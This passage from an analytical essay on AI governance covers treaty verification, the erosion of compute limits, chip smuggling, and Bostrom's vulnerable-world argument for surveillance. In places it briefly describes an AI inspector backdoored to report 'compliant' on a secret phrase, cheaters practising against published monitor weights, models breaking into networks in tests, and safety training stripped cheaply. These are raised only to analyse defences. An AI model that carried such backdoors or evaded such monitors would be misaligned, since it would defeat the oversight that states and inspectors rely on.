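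Letting the inspected state supply the model would be worse, because that state could train it to report "compliant" whenever its input contained a secret phrase. As a compromise, the model's weights could be published so that both sides can test it, but a cheat could then practise on a private copy until it found a text that fools the model every time. Keeping the model secret prevents this but leaves one side unable to examine it.

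Ordinary programs are easier for both sides to agree on than AI inspectors. Lawfare reports a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations. Lawfare argues that people can check code down to the last byte, unlike a human inspector. This works for a short program, but reading every one of a model's billions of weights would not reveal a hidden loyalty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that an AI trusted by both sides would be very useful for testing models, but that this depends on favourable developments in AI technology. Until then, it makes sense to use AI to write and check inspection programs, and to rely on its own judgment only for questions that no program can answer.

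### The same skills help attackers

An AI that can help a designer find flaws in a licence meter can also help a smuggler find them. This is no longer only a theoretical worry, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into networks during security tests. Those were ordinary networks, not sealed chips, but anyone designing controls now has to expect attackers to have similar help. Cankaya assumes the attacker is a state with AI and the best hacking skills in the world.

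Defenders have some advantages. They can search a design for flaws before the factory makes it, and they may be able to prove that a device with a few thousand lines of code is free of whole classes of flaw. Each further violation also adds to a cheating state's risk of being caught.

A state that wants to evade monitoring can build a replica of the monitoring system and practise on it in private, so it need only use attacks that have already worked. It may also have a more capable AI than the inspectors do, particularly if it is one of the leading developers the treaty is meant to restrain. An attacker whose method fails on the replica can try another, while a defender who finds a hardware flaw in a million installed chips may have to replace them. AI would therefore help defenders most if they used it to look for flaws before the chips left the factory, and kept the parts that everyone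 must rely on small enough to check completely.

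## How long could control of chips keep dangerous agents from being built?

Controls on chips would weaken over time even if nobody broke them. A treaty sets its limit in FLOP, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Some chips also escape the controls, and developers can improve a model after training it.

To see what is at stake, suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and that governments block every run above 10²⁴, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP already, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so this assumption puts the danger close to the current frontier. The limit starts with a hundredfold margin. If better methods divide the compute needed by r every year, the margin lasts for

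ln 100 / ln r years.

At r = 10, for example, it lasts two years. The arithmetic is easy, but researchers disagree widely about r.

### How fast does the requirement fall?

In an early measurement, Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

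The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance is usually estimated to fall about threefold a year, a figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho and others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the result more precisely as a halving every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

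In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put the rate at about sixfold a year. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale of ability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves ability when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods. But the three families contain only twelve models, and the plausible range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year.

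The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, also from December 2025. Scher used a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average, with weights he chose himself.

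| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The 60-fold rate deserves the least confidence. Scher's individual lines fell by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year, and a critic in the comments took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, explained the result. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 44-fold for the average and the same 16-fold for the median, and the critic withdrew that objection. The rate remains doubtful for other reasons too, because developers increasingly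 tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models often score higher by computing for longer when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

The two still made similar forecasts. Scher expected that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year later would take about 20 times less compute, and the critic expected about 13 times less, though the critic thought benchmark scores would overstate the real progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that reviews all these estimates, settles on a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Within that range, the hundredfold margin would last between 1.2 and 6.6 years.

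The starting point is just as uncertain, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous agent would take. All the times in the third column would double if it took 10²⁸ FLOP and halve if it took 10²⁵.

### Catching up is easier than going first

Scher's rates describe how quickly others can catch up to an ability that someone has already reached. Progress at the frontier is instead how much further the best models would advance through better methods alone, for a given growth in compute.

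The leader's model can help other developers catch up faster. They know that the ability is possible, and they may learn how the leader achieved it. They can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's essay describes an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of its training compute. To check his own figures, Scher compares two models that the Chinese developer Qwen released seven and a half months apart. The later one did better with about a tenth of the compute.

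In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. They found that differences in training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. The best model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while better methods shared across the industry had the effect of only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But the compute needed to reach one fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. A cap on compute over those years would therefore have done much more to hold back the leaders than to stop others from matching the leaders' earlier results.

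If governments halt development before anyone has trained the dangerous model, the 16-fold and 60-fold rates probably overstate how fast the limit would erode, because nobody could distil that model or copy its recipe. Those rates do apply to a later halt, and governments would then also have to deal with the model itself. A halt that came only just in time would fall between these cases, because developers could still distil models slightly below the dangerous level.

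### Chips beyond the reach of inspectors

Each smuggled chip also becomes more useful as the compute needed to build a dangerous agent falls. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. American authorities had broken it up by December 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Gathered in one place and run at 40% of full speed, they would take about 18 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than six days to perform 10²⁴. One smuggling ring would thus be a minor problem for a ban on today's largest runs, but a serious one after a few years of better methods. Total smuggling must be larger than this one case, but a prosecution doesn't show how much larger.

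Most computing power is in places that are easier to watch. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China has about 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover around nine-tenths. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns against relying too much on such shares, because the untracked chips could still add up to enough for a forbidden run, and the absolute number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Governments might also stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to list the ones in military data centres. Barnett thinks it would be difficult to track chips again once they have spread widely.

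New chips are a smaller worry than those already sold, which Barnett judges considerably harder to track. A country outside the agreement could still try to make its own advanced chips, or someone could invent a way to make them without today's enormous factories. Barnett considers such an invention unlikely in the near term, since new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. New chips are easier to track only if the specialised machinery stays in a few countries, so Barnett wants governments to let it spread only to places likely to accept inspection.

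Developers might also spread one training run over many small sites. The public examples are still much smaller than frontier runs. Covenant-72B, a model that Lidin and others trained over the internet in 2026, has 72 billion weights. A common rule of thumb, which Mertens and colleagues also use, estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. With a trillion tokens, a model of that size would take

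6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is a little under half of the treaty limit and less than a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Decentralised training on this scale could not produce the dangerous model today. But if the compute required fell sixfold each year, it would reach 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP in about three years, even if decentralised runs grew no larger. Those runs will probably grow, because leading companies and small groups keep publishing research on decentralised training. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by restricting the memory or the size of unmonitored clusters, though smaller permitted clusters would make monitoring more intrusive.

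### Finished models and what people add to them

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it without asking its developer. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that lag held, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a closed model would be freely available before most of the inspections described earlier could begin.

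The lag is weaker evidence about what would happen under a halt, because open developers kept within four months of the leaders while they were free to train large models, and a limit on training would restrict them too. The lag mainly shows how little time governments would have if they waited for a closed developer to demonstrate the danger.

Limits on training do little once a dangerous model exists. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. Even a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to other states that no copy remained, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Governments would then have to control the model's use, and running it may take only a few chips. Barnett considers developing or releasing a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

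A model that is harmless when its initial training ends may become more capable if developers train it further on selected tasks or let it compute for longer before answering, as reasoning models do. According to Epoch AI's essay, individual techniques applied after pretraining have often improved models as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and the gain for early reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase on some science and mathematics tests. A tenfold gain would shrink the hundredfold margin to tenfold if it applied to the dangerous ability and the original compute requirement had not allowed for it.

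As a partial remedy, *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes capping the speed at which a system runs as well as the compute used to train it. Its example limits are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running, roughly the full speed of 100,000 leading chips. It would also count the compute of a teacher model towards any model distilled from it, so that a small copy of a large system would not be treated as a small system. That rule closes a gap in principle, but enforcing it would require inspectors to know where a developer's training data came from. The cap on running speed would help only if the dangerous use of a model needed a very large cluster.

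### Is training compute still a good sign of danger?

These problems have led critics to argue that thresholds measured in FLOP already miss much of what makes AI dangerous. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) points out that most AI laws assume developers improve models by enlarging the pretraining run. When he wrote, several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and were turning to reasoning. If improvements come from sources other than pretraining, these laws target the wrong part of development. Many more companies could then produce advanced models, and regulators could no longer concentrate on a few well-known ones.

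Part of this criticism is outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, so developers are still scaling up. But the criticism applies even if pretraining continues to scale. Mertens and colleagues found that even a single company's models can differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into test scores. Two models on the same side of a compute threshold may therefore differ greatly in ability, and a model below it may outperform one above it.

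Small changes to a model can matter too. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training for less than 20 cents. No compute threshold could catch such a change. European guidelines put duties on someone who modifies a model only if the change is significant, and the most dangerous changes may be too small to qualify.

Preventing anyone from reaching a fixed level of danger requires lowering compute thresholds as methods improve, but there is also pressure to raise them. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP catches more models each year as ordinary training runs grow, and Ansari reports a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to spare routine models from paperwork.

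Scher and colleagues concede that they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, and that they use compute as the available proxy. This is reasonable, because nobody can test a model before it exists, but the approximate FLOP of a large run can be estimated in advance from the developer's plans. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute remains a good guide to which models will be the most capable of their time, though it is a much poorer guide to whether a smaller model is safe. A threshold therefore works best as a reason to look closely at the largest runs, with separate capability tests for any model that governments have reason to worry about. A ban that relies on the threshold alone has to set it very low to be safe.

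### Lowering the limit

The draft treaty would let a technical body keep lowering the limit as its protection erodes. Each hundredfold cut would add the same amount of time. A cut from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would extend the protection from 2.6 to 5.1 years if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, or from 1.1 to 2.2 years if it falls 60-fold.

But this remedy works only once or twice. At a limit of 10²² FLOP, inspectors would have to check nearly every chip in the world each month, as Shavit's figures showed. The limit would also catch much harmless work, since it is a tenth of the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. After another hundredfold cut, a single chip could reach the limit in a few days, and a government enforcing it would have to watch small private computers as well as data centres.

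### Would a halt slow the algorithms too?

All the measured rates come from years when developers' compute was growing rapidly. Progress might be slower if that growth stopped, and the table would then be too pessimistic.

There is decent evidence that some improvements help large models far more than small ones. Epoch AI's essay describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The factor would exceed 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP if the trend continued, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ideas at greater scale.

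A review by a University of Chicago team, reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also found that the most important past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A ban on large runs would make such advances harder to discover. If the ban slowed the yearly fall in required compute from sixfold to 2.5-fold, the original margin would last about five years instead of 2.6.

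But the reply has weak points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that past progress favoured large runs, but notes that researchers facing a long-term limit might learn to make better use of small ones, as university laboratories already do. Such progress would undermine the limit. Better training data may matter as much as better algorithms, and it isn't clear that improving data requires ever larger runs. According to Epoch AI's essay, models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

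AI could also take over the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the improved systems then do further research faster. If such a loop is possible, limits on hardware would not prevent a very rapid rise in ability. Epoch AI's essay tentatively argues against this because AI systems doing research would also need compute to test their ideas, but it doesn't rule the loop out. The risk gives governments a reason to halt AI development before models can do most AI research by themselves, since after that even existing models running on permitted chips could gradually make the hardware limits ineffective.

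Governments could restrict the research directly, as the draft treaty would, and Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some restriction of this kind. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so regular interviews with them might reveal a secret programme, or other states might notice that several leading researchers had stopped publishing. But states that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified laboratories too.

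### What a few years would be worth

Even a temporary control has value if people use the time. If the compute needed to build a dangerous agent fell threefold or sixfold a year, governments could complete both steps in Scher and Thiergart's timetable (counting chips within a year and guarding data centres within two) before the requirement reached 10²⁴ FLOP. If it fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, they could finish only the chip count. Putting secure meters inside most chips would take five and a half to eight years, which is too long at any of the four rates unless governments also lowered the limit or slowed the research.

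If the compute limit is cut once, to 10²² FLOP, and the compute needed to build a dangerous agent falls only 2.5-fold a year, the controls might last about ten years. If it falls 60-fold a year, they would last little more than two. Ten years could be enough to build a serious inspection system and make real progress on alignment. Both periods are far shorter than the thirty years or more that Yudkowsky suggested for making superhuman AI safe, so if his estimate is right, compute limits would only provide time for stronger measures.

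Governments would not know how much time they had left. Barnett points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do, so a government might learn only afterwards that it had passed the point of no return. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, that argument could justify almost any restriction at almost any date, because the evidence will always be incomplete. It is more persuasive for the preparations Barnett recommends, such as recording where chips are, keeping their production concentrated and requiring developers to report new capabilities. These would be useful even if the slowest estimate of progress turned out to be right, and a government that later decided against a halt would have lost little by making them.

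## Does the vulnerable-world argument justify surveillance to stop dangerous AI?

As AI training needs less compute, controls on chips have to cover smaller machines, and eventually they might have to cover home computers. The vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known argument for accepting surveillance on that scale. It concerns technology in general, so how much surveillance it justifies for AI depends on how much equipment someone would need to build a dangerous agent.

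### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mix good with bad. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy, and it can't put a ball back after drawing it.

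His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his version, anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the students barred from it would guess the secret, and foreign scientists would rediscover it. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Hardly anyone would want to destroy a city, but among billions of people there would probably be hundreds who did.

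The hypothesis itself says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

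- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly oppose the act.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when they affect vital national security interests.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

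### Which kind of vulnerability is an unbounded agent?

A black ball can do its damage in several ways, which Bostrom sorts into four types.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious individuals or small groups cause it | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have the means to cause it and an incentive to use them | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
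| Type-2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Much more severe global warming |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

An unbounded agent that only a large company or a state can build is mainly a Type-2a problem. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a race to superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. He illustrates this kind of dilemma with the Manhattan Project. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it wouldn't. Suppose the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance of ending all life, and ten more years of study could have settled the question. The project's leaders might still have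 tested the bomb for fear that Germany would build one first.

The agent would be a Type-0 problem if developers would have built it even without a race, because they wrongly thought it was safe. Scientists made a similar mistake before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because one form of lithium contributed energy they hadn't expected. An AI developer could similarly rely on safety tests that miss something important.

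The Type-1 vulnerability applies only once individuals or small groups can build the agent. The many researchers who publish ways to train AI with less compute might make that possible. This would be a Type-2b process if each researcher gained from publishing and contributed only a little to the result.

The type of threat matters because the remedies differ. Bostrom thinks surveillance of citizens is central to stopping Type-1 threats but may do little about Type-2a threats, where governments have reason to do the dangerous thing. Surveillance could even worsen conflict between states. Against a Type-0 threat, monitoring is useless if the monitors share the developers' mistake. So as long as a dangerous agent takes enormous resources, his argument supports agreements between states and better safety tests much more than surveillance of the public.

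### The panopticon, and what Bostrom concludes about it

To show what very intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station. An officer there can question the wearer, or dispatch a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse.

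He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its economic output. That would be about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 is hypothetical, not an estimate of the current cost. He adds that at this price, monitoring would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends such surveillance. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic who defends political liberty and rapid technological progress, took him to mean that even a small probability of a vulnerable world requires continuous control of everyone on Earth. A commenter replied that the sentence in question covers only a biological black ball so powerful that one malicious user could kill billions. Tabarrok then pointed to the paper's policy summary, which states that civilisation "would need a system of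 ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions. In some cases, the system would need to be in place before anyone makes the invention.

The commenter's reading is closer to Bostrom's text. Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. His main claim is a conditional one, that a *general* ability to survive black balls would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. This gives a pro tanto reason to strengthen both, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He offers no overall judgement, and says almost nothing about the drawbacks because people already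 know them well.

Tabarrok still has a point, because the paper leans towards early action. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a disaster might come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the capability in advance and leaving most of it unused, although he accepts that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He also suggests it might be prudent to start with narrower measures in the most worrying fields, such as tracking key materials and equipment, checking customers' identities and protecting whistleblowers. His examples come from biology, but others have proposed much the same measures for AI chips.

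### What if it takes 100,000 chips, one rack or a home computer?

How far a government would have to go beyond those measures depends on what the agent takes to build. Suppose that training takes 90 days, at 40% of the hardware's full speed, and that a home computer has a tenth of the speed of one AI chip. Suppose also that governments want a 99% chance of getting through a year without a single success. If people make n attempts and monitors miss each with probability m, this requires

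(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.99.

The numbers of attempts below are invented for the two larger cases. The home computer figure is based on Bostrom's suggestion that more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter. That would be at least 8,000 people worldwide, each assumed to try once a year.

| | 100,000 chips | One rack of 72 chips | One home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in 90 days | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
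| Cost of chips at $30,000 each | $3 billion | $2 million | Not applicable |
| Whom or what to watch | Chip factories, large data centres and their owners | Nearly every AI chip and the people with access to it | Nearly everyone with a computer |
| Attempts a year | 2 | 50 | 8,000 |
| Share that monitors can miss | 1 in 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

Even this standard leaves about a 10% chance of at least one success over ten years.

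An agent that needs 100,000 chips is like the real atomic bomb, because it depends on something scarce. A cluster that size would draw about 120 megawatts, and all the data-centre processors Nvidia shipped in 2023 would be enough for only about 40 such clusters. Inspectors would have to know where large groups of chips were and what they were computing, but not what anyone said, read or did at home.

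Governments have been able to control nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium, without monitoring what hardware shops sell. According to *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy isn't what makes bombs expensive. Nielsen also quotes the weapons designer Ted Taylor, who said that hardware shops sell most of what a crude bomb needs, apart from plutonium and explosives.

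Christiano (2018) worries that one person's share of humanity's resources might some day be enough to destroy the world easily, and thinks society would need significant changes to cope. The title of his essay gives the principle, *Surveil things, not people*. For AI, this would mean monitoring chips and leaving private life alone. That works as long as a dangerous project needs objects that are scarce, easy to find and unnecessary in an ordinary home.

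The comparison with uranium is imperfect because physics roughly fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Technology can weaken nuclear controls too, and Bostrom advises against research into enriching uranium with lasers because it could make enrichment cheaper and easier to hide. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict algorithm research for the same reason.

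Matching the record of nuclear nonproliferation would also not be good enough for AI. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived partly because none has used one in war since 1945. If a single unbounded agent could endanger everyone, nine failures would be far too many. Inspectors would therefore monitor large clusters much as they monitor uranium, but the controls would have to fail far less often.

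If one rack is enough for dangerous AI, random inspections of data centres would miss too much, so authorities would have to follow nearly every AI chip through sale, resale and repair. The rack would cost about as much as a large house and draw less than 100 kilowatts, and the chips Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone would fill about 55,000 such racks. A 90-day run on one rack would stay below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but reach the level at which monitoring would start.

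This resembles a case in Bostrom's paper in which five people with modest skills could make a biological weapon in a year, and one release could kill billions. That is much harder than making a bomb from glass and a battery, but he still counts it as a Type-1 vulnerability because a single success is enough. He suggests that people should order DNA from a few closely monitored providers instead of owning machines that synthesise it. The equivalent for AI would be to ban private racks and let people rent chips from supervised data centres. The authorities might also check the backgrounds of staff with direct access. These measures would intrude on companies and universities, but most people would hardly notice them.

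The principle of watching dangerous objects rather than people stops working when the object is a home computer. People use home computers for letters, medical records and political organising, so monitoring the computer means monitoring its owner. A commenter on *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* expected that if developers learn to train large models over the internet, watching data centres will no longer be enough and proposals for surveillance will become more invasive.

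Only this case calls for anything close to the panopticon, and it isn't clear that the panopticon would be enough. Bostrom notes that freedom tags could capture everything people type and everything on their screens. But someone could start a training program in a minute and leave it running for three months with the screen off. The authorities would probably also need a monitor inside every computer and a way to stop people from removing it. The system would have to miss no more than one attempt in 800,000, and no AI classifier described earlier is nearly that accurate.

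Garfinkel's *The future of surveillance* describes two outcomes to avoid: surveillance that violates privacy without enough accountability, and surveillance too limited to prevent a security disaster. If building dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips, governments could avoid both. If it takes only a home computer, both might happen, since governments could watch everyone and still miss the attempt that mattered. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, it would take about four years to go from 100,000 chips to one rack, and less than eight to go from 100,000 chips to a home computer. The vulnerable-world argument therefore supports using those years well more than it supports mass surveillance afterwards.

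### Would faster progress be safer?

Tabarrok argues that the best protection against a dangerous technology is usually another technology. Vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defend people against an engineered disease without surveillance. If every dangerous technology has such an antidote, people should research new technologies as widely and quickly as possible. Wider research makes the antidote more likely to arrive no later than the danger, and faster research shortens the wait if it comes later.

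Drawing widely helps, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together about 9% of the time, and the black ball still comes out first about 45% of the time.

Faster research helps if the defense against a dangerous technology is another invention, but it does harm if the defense is an institution. If the danger would arrive in ten years and the defense in fifteen, doubling the pace of all research brings them forward to five years and seven and a half. The dangerous gap shrinks from five years to two and a half, as Tabarrok says. But people also have only half as long to prepare, and governments don't negotiate treaties or train inspectors twice as fast because researchers are working faster.

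A commenter on Tabarrok's essay also objected that inventing a protective technology is not the same as having it in place. Some dangerous technologies need to be used only once to do their damage, while their antidotes may have to work everywhere all the time. A reliable alignment method is the obvious antidote to an unbounded agent, but it would protect people only if every developer able to build such an agent used it.

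Tabarrok is more convincing about the panopticon. It would need an AI that received recordings of almost everything people did and could alert armed officers, which he considers a massive risk in itself. Bostrom's system leaves the decisions to people, but they would see only what the AI showed them, so the system would have much the same safety problem as Goertzel's AI Nanny. Tabarrok also thinks that a world government with such powers would itself be a catastrophic risk. That danger grows with the amount of surveillance and is much smaller for a register of chips.

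### Can anyone know whether the world is vulnerable?

Nielsen points out that nobody can test the vulnerable-world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He thinks many technologists assume this without arguing for it, and that a century of science should make them doubt it.

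To show how a danger could stay hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and once they understood the chemistry, a spark with a little oxygen might set the planet alight. He hasn't done the detailed calculations. The example makes it plausible that people could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it, though it gives no estimate of how likely that is.

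Nielsen also observes that no technology is dangerous by itself. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building codes, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity. An unbounded agent would likewise be more dangerous in a world with insecure computers. He is very reluctant to accept the panopticon and suspects there are other solutions, but he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance" that suppresses catastrophic risks while protecting liberty at least as well as today's laws do.

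Uncertainty about the vulnerable-world hypothesis counts against general surveillance more than against chip controls. To justify tracking large computing clusters, a government needs evidence only about AI, and it can revise the rules as that evidence changes. But the only argument for watching the whole population in case an unknown invention proves disastrous is the hypothesis itself.

### Do enough people want a catastrophe?

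Another critic of Bostrom's argument doubts that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Terrorists usually have political aims, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them. Groups that want destruction for its own sake are fewer and probably less capable. The critic notes that it already seems possible to do terrible things, and some people would like to, yet global catastrophes have not followed. Either they are harder to cause than they look, or the people who want them are less competent than others fear, or existing precautions work better than expected.

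This is a reasonable check on alarming scenarios, but it gives limited comfort. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom also argues that halving the number of people with such motives would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. For example, if a disaster needs between one and 100,000 willing people, and each of the five tenfold ranges in between is equally likely, halving the number of willing people covers only about 0.3 of one range. The chance that enough people are willing then falls by about six percentage points.

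For AI, the objection has a more basic weakness, because someone can build a dangerous agent without wanting to harm anyone. Bostrom describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, in which no malicious person is needed. A hobbyist who tells a capable agent to make as much money as possible may only want to pay off a mortgage. If ten million people ran such experiments at home and one in a thousand produced an unbounded agent by mistake, there would be 10,000 such agents, more than the 8,000 deliberate attempts assumed above. The few companies that could fill a data centre with 100,000 chips also have no wish to end civilisation, and the danger comes from their mistakes and their rivalry.

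Accidental builders are also easier to stop. Warnings, safer tools and the threat of losing a licence would influence most of them but would not deter someone who wanted a catastrophe. Monitoring aimed at ordinary developers could work with a higher miss rate than the table suggests, because fewer of them would try to build an unbounded agent. It would still have to cover well-meaning companies, since a developer that is certain its agent is safe may think the rule is mistaken and break it.

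## What would prevention cost in liberty, and which designs reduce the cost?

Chip monitoring would intrude far less than the cameras and microphones of Bostrom's panopticon, but it would still restrict many people who would never build a dangerous agent. The burdens fall on different groups, so a design that spares one group can leave another worse off.

### Who would bear the costs

Cloud customers would lose some privacy, and a lower reporting threshold would affect more of them. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would start at 10²² FLOP. A university group would exceed that level if it rented eight leading chips for two months and ran them at 40% of full speed, which would cost about $23,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

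Researchers would lose some freedom to investigate and publish. The draft treaty would restrict work on better training algorithms, even for someone who had found a cheaper way to train a model that reads X-rays. Unlike a rule about machines, this would forbid ideas. In 1979 the United States government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A ban on publishing algorithms could easily restrict researchers in the same way without keeping the algorithms secret.

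Buyers would have less control over a licensed chip than over most things they own, because it would stop working if someone else withheld permission. Most proposals exempt home computers, so for now this restriction would affect data centres and the businesses that depend on them.

AI developers would risk losing trade secrets to inspectors. The loss could be worst for a small company whose main asset is a single training method. Staff would be affected too, since some verification plans include regular interviews with leading researchers, and encryption can't protect secrets they reveal in conversation.

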